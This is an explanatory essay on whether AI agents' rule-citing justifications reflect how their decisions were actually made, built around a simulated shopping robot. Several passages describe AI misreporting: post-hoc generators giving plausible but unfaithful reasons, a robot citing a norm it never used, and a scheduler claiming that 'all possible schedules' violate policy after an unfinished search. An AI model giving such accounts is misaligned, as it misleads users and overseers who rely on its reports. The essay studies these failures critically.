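# When an AI agent cites a rule: whether the justification matches how the decision was made

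## Rules, reasons and what it means for a justification to be faithful

A rule-citing justification defends or explains an action by naming a rule that the agent supposedly follows. People often give them ("I can't accept that, it's against company policy"), and artificial agents such as planning robots, trained control systems and chatbots can too. Such a justification can fail because the rule is bad or doesn't apply to the case. It can also fail when the rule is good but played no part in the decision, which is hard to detect because nothing in the statement itself looks wrong.

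*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot shopping for its owner. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one. It is physically able to take things without paying. It has a rule to bring home everything the owner wants, and a stronger rule against shoplifting. It buys the glasses and leaves. When the owner asks why it did not leave with everything, the robot answers that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules".

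### The robot's two rules

The robot's designers wrote its rules in an extended form of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time. LTL takes the ordinary connectives of logic, such as ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", and adds operators for time. G in front of a statement means that it holds now and at every later step. F means that it holds now or at some later step. For any item *o* in the shop, the two rules are:

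**G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*))

**F** (leave ∧ holding(*o*))

The formula with G is the rule against shoplifting, under which the robot must never leave while holding an item it has not bought. The formula with F is the errand, which requires the robot to leave at some step while holding the item. Plain LTL has no variable like *o*. Kasenberg and colleagues added it so that they could count a separate violation for each item that breaks a rule.

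A formula of this kind is true or false of a whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions an agent goes through. That suits norms well. Walking out of a shop with a pair of glasses is theft or a normal Tuesday depending on what happened at the till beforehand. With money for one item, the robot's main options look like this:

| Trajectory | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
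| Buy one item, leave with it | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy one item, take the other unpaid, leave | 1 | 0 |
| Take both unpaid, leave | 2 | 0 |

To choose among these, the robot needs to know how the rules compare. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, describe two ways to specify this, priority and weight. Priority ranks rules that the agent may never trade off against each other. The rule against shoplifting has priority 1 and the errand has priority 0, so the robot compares thefts first and looks at missing items only to break ties. Weight determines how the agent trades off rules of equal priority. The agent multiplies each rule's violations by its weight, adds the results, and picks the trajectory with the lowest total, called the violation cost.

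If both rules instead have the same priority, with a weight of 1 for each theft and 2 for each missing item, the honest purchase carries a penalty of 2, while buying the watch and walking out with the glasses carries a penalty of 1, so the robot steals. It could still accurately recite the rule against shoplifting as one of its rules. Little can therefore be inferred about an agent's conduct from a list of its rules without knowing how they rank.

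The rules explain why the robot came home with one item, but neither rule favors the glasses over the watch.

### Rules that people write and rules that agents learn

Someone typed in those two rules. Researchers in normative multi-agent systems typically stipulate a set of norms and then study agents that try to comply with them, according to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026). An agent can instead learn its norms. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts by trial and error and adjusts its behavior to collect more of a numerical reward, which people can supply as feedback on its actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent starts from examples of good behavior and infers a reward that would produce them. With either method, the agent may learn a mistaken norm, meaning one that differs from the norm people intended.

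A learned policy, a mapping from situations to actions that the agent acquired by training, also contains no written rule for the agent to quote. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification for a decision beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". They observe that a host who serves a vegan lunch can get away with saying that it seemed right, while most of us would want more than that from a machine. An obvious and tempting response is to add a second component that looks at the decision afterwards and names a suitable rule. The result is a post-hoc citation.

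### Faithful and plausible

The usual vocabulary for how a justification can go wrong comes from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two qualities that other researchers often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They trace the term "faithful" to 1985, but current usage largely follows their distinction.

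One of their illustrations is close to the post-hoc citation: a generator that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its training rewards text that reads like a good human explanation, whether or not it matches the model's actual processing. They then imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, they suggest, since an implausible one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

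Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot measure faithfulness, and neither can testing whether the explanation is useful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer. Yet every highlight would be a false account of what the model did.

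They also expected strict faithfulness to be unattainable for neural networks, since any explanation simpler than the process it describes leaves something out, and they asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. This has proved difficult. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares two common tests for explanations that pick out the important words in a text. One test keeps only those words and checks whether the model's confidence holds up, while the other deletes them and checks whether it falls. The two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, which an evaluator has to complete by deciding exactly how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model.

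An agent that cites a rule makes the fairly definite claim that the rule took part, in the way the statement implies, in the procedure that produced the decision. The law sometimes requires such claims to be true. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state its "principal reasons", and Shanklin and colleagues read the regulation as requiring the reasons the model's decision was actually based on.

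### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Faithfulness is a standard for explanations, and it may not apply to justifications. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as an account of what actually happened in the decision process. A justification offers reasons meant to show that the decision was acceptable.

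Tajouri and colleagues' loan examples show the difference between an explanation and a justification. In the explanation, a credit model starts from a base risk score of 0.4, adds 0.3 for recent defaults and 0.2 for low income, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job, giving 0.8, which is over the limit. In the justification, the lender tells the applicant that credit policy, following national regulation, forbids loans to people whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45%, and that the regulation exists to keep borrowers from taking on too much debt. Tajouri and colleagues model this justification on the work of Henin and Le Métayer, who hold that explanations and justifications differ in kind. If both statements concerned the same applicant, the regulation might well be a good ground for refusing the loan, but debt would not have contributed to the score, because the factors listed in the explanation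 account for all of it.

A robot that says "I left the watch because taking it would have been stealing" gives the owner a reason to accept what it did and also makes a claim about how it decided. The owner can agree with the reason and still be wrong about how the robot decided. The distinction also matters in practice because, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that nobody recorded.

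### Acting for a reason, acting from a rule

Philosophers first studied this problem in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that favor an action from reasons that motivate the person who does it. A government might tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, or because some of its members own shares in a company that makes low-sugar drinks. The health benefit favors the tax in both cases, but in the second it is not, or not fully, the government's reason for the tax.

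Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" is the classic statement of the difference between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason. Someone may have a reason to do something, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). Davidson thought that the reason for which someone acts is the one that caused the action. He later saw that this needs a qualification. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason. Similarly, suppose a robot takes so long to check its plans against a rule forbidding shoplifting that the shop closes and it goes home with nothing. The rule caused the robot to return without the goods, but it never counted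 against any plan.

An agent can also act on the reason it cites when that reason is a bad one. Suppose the robot pays for the glasses, its record of the sale fails, and it puts them back on the shelf, citing the rule against shoplifting. The citation is faithful, but nothing actually favored returning the glasses. In a similar example from the Encyclopedia, Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place.

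Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished between rules that fit behavior, meaning they describe it truly, and rules that guide it, meaning they help cause it. He imagined two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by one system, boys at another school learn it by the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the half who learned by it. Others describe the same contrast as acting in accordance with a rule and acting from it.

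As Yamada (2010) notes in *Rule Following*, any action fits infinitely many rules, because one can always write a rule that requires the action under some condition that happens to hold. The robot that leaves with the glasses it paid for also conforms to "never carry two things" and "never leave with a watch". For a rule to guide behavior, Quine also required that the person know the rule and be able to state it. This doesn't help much with a chatbot, which can state almost any rule on request, so the test has to rely on its causal half, that the rule caused the behavior. Asking the agent which rule guided it is not enough either. Quine considered asking native speakers which of two equivalent grammars was really theirs, and objected that this asks them the very question we lack a test for.

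Suppose a second robot is sent on the same errand. Its designers trained it by trial and error in shops where every item carries a security tag. Paying switches the tag off, but a live tag at the door sets off an alarm, which reduces the robot's reward. The robot has learned to keep live tags away from doors. It buys the glasses and leaves the watch on the shelf. A separate text generator supplies the sentence "I left the watch because I must not take goods I have not paid for."

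The rule is sound, and most people would endorse it. The robot's trajectory satisfies the G formula at every step. But this robot paid only to silence the tags, and the rule in its justification played no part in what it did. At a market stall with no tags, it may well take the watch without paying, which the planning robot would never do. In the original shop, the two robots make the same purchase and could give the same justification.

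Some philosophers would say that the second robot did the right thing, but not for the right reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with a donor who gives to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. For language models, Haas and colleagues (2026) separate moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) recounts their worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

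People disagree about how much any of this should count against the second robot's sentence. On one view, an agent should compute its justification from the same ranked and weighted rules that selected the action, as Kasenberg and colleagues do in their work. On another, a rule fitted to the agent's behavior afterwards is good enough if it predicts what the agent will do. On a third, a justification should be judged only by the reasons it offers, regardless of how it was produced. Muralidharan and Savulescu take a position close to this one. They would rather have an algorithm help people understand why its decision is correct than open its inner workings to inspection.

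## The view that justifications should be computed from the agent's own objective

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, proposed a standard under which a robot that has only learned to keep live security tags away from doors should not tell its owner that it was avoiding theft. In Langley's terms, an agent has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, and justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. Langley argues that plausible rationalizations are not acceptable when nobody can interpret the agent's decision procedure. Agents should decide in ways that people can follow, and "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice".

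Langley's main example is a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to the hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and drives on the sidewalk, and afterwards explains that saving a life had priority over traffic law and politeness. This is a good defense if the driver did rank things that way, but someone who drove on the sidewalk for fun while taking a sick friend to the hospital could give the same explanation.

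Langley expects justified agency to take little extra work to build. If a planner already weighs goals and can report how they affected its choice, designers can add norms as further goals, and the planner will report their effects too. Langley offers this as a hypothesis to test, since norms may need kinds of explanation that goals do not. Langley also proposes that the agent store the options it considers while planning and its grounds for preferring one, so that it can look these up when someone asks.

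### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against the obvious alternative, which is to leave the opaque agent as it is and add an explanation. Her argument concerned models that inform decisions about bail, parole and medical care. Developers often explain such a model by fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs. Rudin points out that if the simple model always matched the original, nobody would need the original, so the simple model must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which ones.

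Even near-perfect agreement on outputs would not make the explanation faithful. Rudin imagines a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in the US data, so a second model could predict the first one's outputs fairly well from race. Using the second model as an explanation would then wrongly attribute a defendant's high risk score to his being black. Rudin suspects that the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin says COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

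Rudin would rather use a model that people can read in the first place. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offenses performed about as well as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. With such a list, the rule that applies to a defendant is the explanation. (One of the three predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, so a defendant could get a perfectly faithful explanation and still think it an outrageous reason to be kept in jail.)

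The argument from imperfect copies is limited because it applies to a copy of a whole model, and a statement about a single decision doesn't have to be a copy of anything. "I left the watch because taking it would have been stealing" omits nearly everything about the robot's planner and may still be true. The argument from race is more serious for rule-citing justifications, because a rule can match a model's outputs while naming something the model never used. Rudin's claim that readable models are nearly as accurate as other models is also strongest for tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records. Rudin allows that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

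Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, make the corresponding argument about robots that work among people. Suppose a robot bumps into someone and says that it was just trying to help. They call this "crass and manipulative" if nothing in the robot's architecture represents helping, because the norm it cites then has no necessary connection to how it chooses. They borrow a standard example from the philosophy of science. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun are enough to calculate the pole's height, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. Likewise, a norm that merely correlates with a robot's behavior does not explain that behavior.

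A philosophical argument supports the same kind of design. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish overall verdicts, such as that an action was permissible, from the considerations that count for or against the action, and they favor systems that explain the verdicts by the considerations. A planner with weighted rules is well suited to this because its verdict on a trajectory is the result of combining the rules. They add that explaining why something counts as a consideration is a largely separate job, so the shopping robot can explain why it left the watch without being able to explain what is wrong with shoplifting.

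### How the robot chooses

The shopping robot exists only in simulation. Kasenberg and colleagues published its full algorithm in 2020. The planner begins with a model of the shop, which lists the possible states, the robot's available actions, and the state that follows each action. But the rules apply to whole trajectories, and the current state of the shop may not show everything relevant that happened earlier. The planner therefore converts each rule into a finite state machine for each item, so two rules and two items produce four machines. Each machine processes the trajectory one step at a time and stores only what matters for its rule. The machine for "do not steal the watch" starts at "no theft so far" and switches permanently to "theft" if the robot leaves with the watch unpaid. The machine for "bring home the watch" starts at "not yet" and switches permanently to "done" once the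 robot brings the watch home.

The planner then merges the shop and the four machines into a larger "product" environment. Each state in it has the form

(*s*, *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃, *q*₄)

where *s* is the state of the shop and each *q* is the current condition of one machine. A single product state thus contains everything about the past that the rules care about, and the planner can choose the next action without consulting the history.

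Each machine also yields a number, which is 1 for a goal the robot has achieved, −1 for a prohibition it has broken, and 0 otherwise. These numbers form the satisfaction vector. The method only handles rules that a finite stretch of behavior can satisfy or break, so it excludes a rule such as "keep coming back to the shop forever".

In the table below, the vector lists the errand for the glasses, the errand for the watch, theft of the glasses and theft of the watch, in that order. The third column counts violations, as the 2019 version of the system does. The last column gives the violation cost if both rules have the same priority, with weight *s* for each theft and *e* for each missing item.

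| Trajectory | Satisfaction vector | Thefts, missing items | Cost at equal priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses, leave | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 1 | *e* |
| Leave with nothing | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 2 | 2*e* |
| Buy the watch, take the glasses unpaid, leave | (1, 1, −1, 0) | 1, 0 | *s* |
| Take both unpaid, leave | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2, 0 | 2*s* |

The planner adds up the weighted entries at each priority level and compares the totals from the highest level down. The rule against shoplifting ranks above the errand, so the planner first eliminates both trajectories that include a theft. It then chooses buying the glasses over leaving with nothing.

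When the two rules have equal priority, the robot's choice depends only on their weights. It buys one item and steals nothing if *e* is smaller than *s*, and buys one and steals the other if *s* is smaller than *e*. If the weights are equal, it has no preference between these options. The published example gives both rules a weight of 1, which has no effect as long as their priorities differ. Without the priorities, those weights would make the robot indifferent between stealing the second item and leaving it.

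A robot with weights *s* = 1.1 and *e* = 1 at equal priority would behave in this shop exactly like the robot with ranked priorities, and give the same answers. The two would differ if they were sent for two items that they could afford but could carry only in a bag they couldn't afford. The penalty is 1.1 for stealing the bag and 2 for going home without the items, so the robot with weights would steal the bag, while the robot with ranked priorities would not. Kasenberg and colleagues note that a designer could imitate priorities by giving the more important rule a weight larger than all the lesser ones combined, but that requires knowing in advance how many objects the robot might meet.

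### How it answers a "why" question

The owner's question has the form "Why ψ?", where ψ is a property of the trajectory written in temporal logic, such as "the robot never left with the watch". The algorithm answers it in up to three steps.

1. It checks whether ψ is true of what the robot did. If not, the question has a false premise and the robot corrects it. When the owner asks why it didn't buy anything, the robot answers "I bought the glasses".
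2. It checks whether ψ could have been false, by running the planner with ¬ψ as the only rule. If no trajectory makes ψ false, the robot answers that the alternative was impossible. This is its reply when the owner asks why it didn't buy everything, as it had money for only one item.
3. It looks for the best alternative trajectory, meaning the best course of action in which ψ is false. It restores the original rules, adds ¬ψ at a priority above all of them, and plans again. Because the planner compares the highest priority first, it will accept any violation of the original rules that it needs in order to make ψ false, but no worse ones than necessary.

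When the owner asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the question reaches the third step. The best alternative is to pick up both items, buy the watch, and walk out without paying for the glasses. That would involve one theft and no missing items, while what the robot did involved no thefts and one missing item. The robot replies that leaving with everything would have broken more important rules. It can then describe the alternative, name the rule it would have broken, and compare the violations.

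The algorithm also finds the minimal evidence for each violation, meaning the smallest set of facts about particular moments that proves the rule was broken. If the robot picks up an item and leaves, three facts about the moment of leaving are enough: it has left, it is holding the item, and it has not bought it. The robot's replies don't currently include these facts, but an owner who doubted the accusation of theft could in principle inspect them.

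Such a justification can be called faithful by construction because it compares the robot's actual trajectory, which is the best available under its rules, with the best trajectory in which ψ is false. The alternative therefore can't be better. If it is worse, then so is every other trajectory in which ψ is false, and the robot's ranking of its rules required ψ. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the comparison accurately explains why the robot acted as it did and, particularly for norms, can also justify the action.

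The robot works out the alternative trajectory only after the user asks, so it may not have compared the two trajectories when it was deciding. Arnold and colleagues say only that the comparison approximates the robot's reasoning well. The justification comes after the decision, as a rationalization does, but unlike a post-hoc citation, it is produced by the planner that made the decision, using the same rules, weights and model of the shop. Replanning around the user's question also works without norms. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a web tool for problems that mix discrete actions with continuous change. The tool builds the user's suggestion into the planning problem, plans again, and compares the two plans on measures such as length and duration.

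### When no rule explains the choice

The owner can also ask why the robot bought the glasses. The best alternative is to buy the watch instead, which results in no thefts and one missing item, like the actual trajectory. The robot in Kasenberg and colleagues answers that it had another option, which "would not have broken more important rules". This is true, so no rule explains the choice of glasses over watch. As Arnold and colleagues acknowledge, the planner chooses arbitrarily among equally good trajectories.

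The most attractive feature of this approach may be that the planner reports a tie instead of giving a reason that merely sounds sensible. A text generator trained on human explanations could easily produce a reason for choosing the glasses, such as that they were more useful or closer to the till, and most owners would believe it.

But an owner who asks "Why did you buy the glasses?" may want to know why the robot spent the money at all. The rules do explain that, because leaving with nothing would have meant two missing items. The algorithm always uses the best alternative for comparison, which here is the watch. Other systems let the user choose the alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with agents that choose actions by working down a tree of goals and plans ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention), and it uses that tree to explain their actions. If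 the user asks why the agent did X and not F, the method filters out every goal and plan that lies above both, since what they share can't explain the difference.

### What the guarantee assumes

The argument for faithfulness depends on the robot's actual trajectory being the best available. Kasenberg and colleagues (2019) assume that the agent has computed an optimal policy and carried it out, so their system has replies for alternatives that are worse or equally good, but none for a better one. It therefore cannot explain a poor choice, although that is when an owner is most likely to ask.

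Optimal planning also takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with inputs such as the number of rules. Each additional item in the shop adds two machines, which can quadruple the number of product states. With twenty items, the forty machines have up to about a trillion combinations of conditions, not counting the states of the shop. A robot in a real supermarket would have to plan approximately, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

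The algorithm also assumes a deterministic environment, in which each action has only one possible result. If the till sometimes rejects the robot's card, an alternative plan could lead to any of several trajectories, so there is no single trajectory to use for comparison. Kasenberg and colleagues say it is unclear how an agent should explain itself in such cases, especially if it planned well but had bad luck.

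The robot must also know how its environment works and observe it fully. If it wrongly believes the till is closed, it will say that buying the glasses was impossible, which accurately reports its planning but misinforms its owner about the shop. The predicates in the rules must be correct too. For example, "bought" must be true of exactly the goods the robot has paid for. An agent that learns its predicates from examples can learn them wrongly.

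An experiment on facial expressions shows how much these two kinds of accuracy can differ. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, trained a model to name the muscle movements behind an emotion, following a causal graph of which movements matter for which emotion. On a task with seven emotion classes, the training raised the explanations' fidelity to the graph from 0.50 to 0.84. With a graph learned from data, the explanations' agreement with the movements actually present in the face stayed at 0.24, no better than a control. It rose to 0.59 only with a verified graph. Their model is very different from a planner, but the same limit applies to the robot, whose justifications can be no more accurate about the shop than its model of the shop is.

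A less obvious assumption is that the agent's rules have not changed since the decision. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the owner can change the robot's rules in conversation. This can help the owner find out what a rule does. When the owner tells the robot to suppose that it didn't have to bring everything home, it replies that it would simply have left the store. The owner can also add a rule permanently. In one dialogue, the owner tells the robot after the shopping trip that it must not leave the store. When the robot is then asked which rules it broke, it includes leaving the store, although no rule forbade this at the time.

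Suppose the owner instead adds "you must not buy the glasses" and then asks why the robot bought them. New rules take priority over old ones in this system, so when the robot replans, it will find that buying the watch would have been better, and it has no reply for that case. Langley's proposal to store the reasons at the time of the decision would avoid the problem. Recomputing them is convenient, but it recovers the original reasons only if the agent's rules, model and planner haven't changed.

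### A planner that looks two steps ahead

Limited planning can do worse than leave the robot without an answer. Kasenberg and colleagues do not give the following example, but it can be derived from their algorithm. Take the robot with its usual rules and priorities, and let its planner consider only two actions ahead. Buying the glasses and taking them home requires three: pick up, buy, leave. Within two actions, the relevant options are these:

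| Plan | Thefts | Missing items |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 2 |
| Pick up the glasses, buy them | 0 | 2 |
| Pick up the glasses, leave | 1 | 1 |

The second plan ends with the robot still in the shop, so the robot hasn't brought anything home yet, and the plan ties with leaving at once. Kasenberg and colleagues mention that a designer can add a lowest-priority preference for shorter trajectories. With that preference, the robot leaves at once with nothing, and its money is unspent.

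The owner asks the robot why it did not buy the glasses and leave with them. The question's premise is correct, so the algorithm uses the same two-step planner to look for a trajectory in which the robot does both. It finds none, and the robot answers that this was impossible.

If the owner asks only why the robot did not leave with the glasses, the planner finds that it could have picked them up and left, which is theft. The robot therefore answers that it could have left with the glasses but that this would have broken more important rules. The rule against shoplifting shaped the decision, since without it the robot would have taken the glasses. The justification accurately describes the procedure that produced the decision, but the owner will conclude that the robot had to choose between stealing the glasses and going home without them.

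Giving the robot a better planner for answering questions would not solve this. A planner that looks three steps ahead finds the honest purchase, which has no thefts and one missing item and is better than what the robot did. The system is then back at the case where it has no reply. The owner needs to hear something like "I didn't look far enough ahead to find that option", which cites no rule. An agent with limited planning will often need to give that answer, but it can't if it can only justify itself by its rules.

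### From formulas to English

The guarantee covers the comparison of trajectories, but a separate component turns the result into English and loses some accuracy. On the errand, the robot incurs a penalty for each missing item, so the rule amounts to "leave with as many things as possible". The robot states it as "I must leave the store while holding everything". Kasenberg and colleagues chose this wording in 2019 because a more exact phrase would have made the sentences needlessly complex. It sounds fine in conversation, but it misstates the rule. If the rule literally demanded everything, leaving with one item out of two would be as much of a failure as leaving with none, and the robot would have had no reason to buy the glasses.

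The phrase "more important rules" is a fixed template that the system uses whenever the alternative is worse. Suppose the owner asks why the robot bought anything at all. The best alternative is to leave with nothing, which breaks the errand rule twice instead of once. The robot would reply that this would have broken more important rules, when in fact it would have broken the same rule again. The owner can discover this by asking how the alternative would have been worse. Arnold and colleagues defend the design by arguing that the first reply is accurate but imprecise and that follow-up questions supply the detail, though "imprecise" seems too mild a description of the reply in this case.

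Translation can also fail in the other direction, from the owner's English into logic. "Why didn't you leave with everything?" asks why there is some item that the robot never left with, or in symbols ∃*x* **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*x*)). In the 2020 paper's table of sample questions, the formula has ∀*x*, "for every item", in place of ∃*x*, which changes the question to why the robot left with nothing. Since the robot left with the glasses, the algorithm would have to reject the premise and could not give the listed reply about more important rules. The table probably contains a slip, since Arnold and colleagues print the formula with ∃*x* in 2021. But if a parser made the same slip, the robot would give a correct answer to a different question from the one its owner asked.

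Kasenberg and colleagues tested the dialogues in 2019 on 89 people recruited online. Participants found them more intelligible than two simpler versions and felt they better understood how the robot makes decisions. Their trust in the robot's ability to obey norms was significantly higher than with one of the simpler versions, but not the other. The 2020 paper cautions that all three versions used the same underlying explanation algorithm and differed mainly in their language, so the study does not show that the algorithm itself is useful.

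### Agents that follow written policies

More recent systems apply the same idea to policies like those an organization might write. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) extends a formal language for stating what an agent is permitted and obliged to do, so that each policy can carry a penalty for breaking it. The paper's planner lets an agent deviate from policy when a high-stakes goal requires it. Among plans that break some policy, the planner prefers those with the mildest penalties.

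*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) adds explanations and tries them on a nurse-scheduling program with twenty policies. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus the number of nurses missing, and the penalty for overriding a nurse's preference is 3. Merhout and Inclezan set the staffing penalty higher because an understaffed shift is a greater threat to the hospital. But the penalties are weights, not priorities, so if the program minimizes the total, it will leave a shift one nurse short (6 points) rather than override three nurses' preferences (9 points). A hospital that never wanted that trade would need something like the shopping robot's priorities.

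To explain a decision, the program forbids it and draws up the schedule again. For example, when a user asks why a nurse named Zelda has February 3 off, the program looks for a schedule in which she doesn't, and incurs a 3-point penalty for violating the policy that her first weekly day off should be a Saturday. It reports that without this day off, "all possible schedules would violate policies", and names the Saturday policy. As with the robot, the program identifies the policy it cites using the same process that made the schedule.

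The explanation for another nurse, Howard, comes close to the two-step planner's mistake. The user asks why he isn't on the day shift on February 8. Howard has no preferences of his own, so the program must search through everyone else's to see whether he could fit, and it gets stuck. Merhout and Inclezan stop the search after five seconds and treat the latest schedule it has found as the best one. That schedule moves another nurse, Yanni, to the night shift, against her preference. The program again outputs the claim that all possible schedules would violate policies, which an unfinished search can't establish. It adds a note that other schedules may violate different policies, but leaves out the possibility that some schedule violates none.

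Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said each made sense without rereading. Three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule and five wanted more about Howard's, including one who thought the explanation should replace the note with all the reasons for the decision. The survey questions were about whether the explanations were clear and sufficient, which people can judge without knowing whether the program had checked all possible schedules.

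## The view that a rule which predicts the agent's behavior is enough

The most capable agents are mostly trained neural networks. Unlike the shopping robot, they have no written rules from which to compute a justification, and Topin and Veloso (2019) point out in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that operators have to trust such agents blindly. Anyone who accepts only justifications that are faithful by construction must either avoid these agents or use them without justifications.

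Another view is that explanations should be judged by what people use them for. An owner who sends a robot shopping every week mostly wants to know what it will do next week. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people better predict the model's answers to similar questions. This definition is looser than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it doesn't require an accurate account of the procedure behind the decision. On this view, "it doesn't take unpaid goods" is a perfectly good explanation for the owner of a robot that never takes them, whatever goes on inside the robot.

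People also seem to like this kind of explanation. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa et al., 2018) reports a pilot survey of 82 people in which users preferred explanations of an agent's policy to explanations of single actions. But a preference shows only that an explanation is attractive, and researchers have not always asked for more than that. Ehsan and colleagues introduced "rationalization" in 2018. As Topin and Veloso describe it, the system learns from human explanations to produce an English sentence for each of the agent's actions. The training does not check these sentences against what the agent does next.

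Other early methods did try to capture the agent's behavior. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lists among earlier work a 2019 paper in which Coppens and colleagues distilled trained policies into soft decision trees, whose branches carry probabilities. Topin and Veloso grouped the states that an agent treats alike and drew a graph of how it moves between the groups. A reader can use the graph to predict the agent's next several actions.

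### How to fit a rule to an agent

A surrogate rule is a readable rule fitted to the behavior of an agent that does not use that rule. To make one, researchers record the agent's trajectories, choose a vocabulary of predicates, and search through formulas or trees built from that vocabulary. They score each candidate by how well it fits the recordings, usually favoring short ones somewhat, and keep the best.

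Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, did this for agents in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the main objective was to destroy the enemy's command center. They recorded 1,000 games from each of three agents: one trained by reinforcement learning, an "expert" that followed six handwritten rules, and one that acted at random. They described each game with 51 features, such as whether the command center had defenders, and sorted the games into clusters of similar play. They then filled in templates. One of them is roughly

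**F** (*C* ∧ **X** **G** *A*)

where X means "at the next step". It reads: at some point condition *C* holds, and from the next step on, for a set period, the agent does *A*.

Their G is less strict than the one in the robot's rules. It requires *A* to hold for at least a chosen share of the period, such as 90%, because otherwise an agent that does something 95% of the time would never count as doing it. This makes sense for battlefield tactics but much less for prohibitions. With a 90% threshold, a robot that browses for nineteen steps and steals a watch on the twentieth would satisfy a rule against stealing, because it refrained from stealing 95% of the time.

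To score a formula, Sequeira and colleagues compare *p*, the share of the agent's games that satisfy it, with *q*, the share of the random agent's games that do. The score is zero if *p* is less than *q*, and otherwise

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

If all of the agent's games satisfy the formula and half of the random games do, the score is about 0.69. If 95% of the random games satisfy it too, the score drops to about 0.05. A high score therefore means the formula is distinctive of this agent.

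The same scoring applies to the robot that learned to keep live security tags away from doors. If a robot acting at random would leave with unpaid goods half the time, "never leave with unpaid goods" and "never take a live tag through the door" both score 0.69. In a shop where every item has a tag and only paying switches it off, the two formulas are true of exactly the same trajectories, so more recordings from that shop will never distinguish them.

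Sequeira and colleagues could check their method on the expert agent because they knew its rules, and the results matched well. For example, one handwritten rule tells the expert to attack the command center directly if the way is clear and nobody is defending it, and the search found a formula in which the expert attacks the command center when no defenders are present. But the researchers had chosen the features partly by looking at the expert's policy, so the search started with features relevant to the expert's rules. The trained agent, which destroyed the command center in 13% of its games compared with 52% for the expert, has no list of rules, so they could only check its formulas against replays of its games.

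### What the fitted rule leaves out

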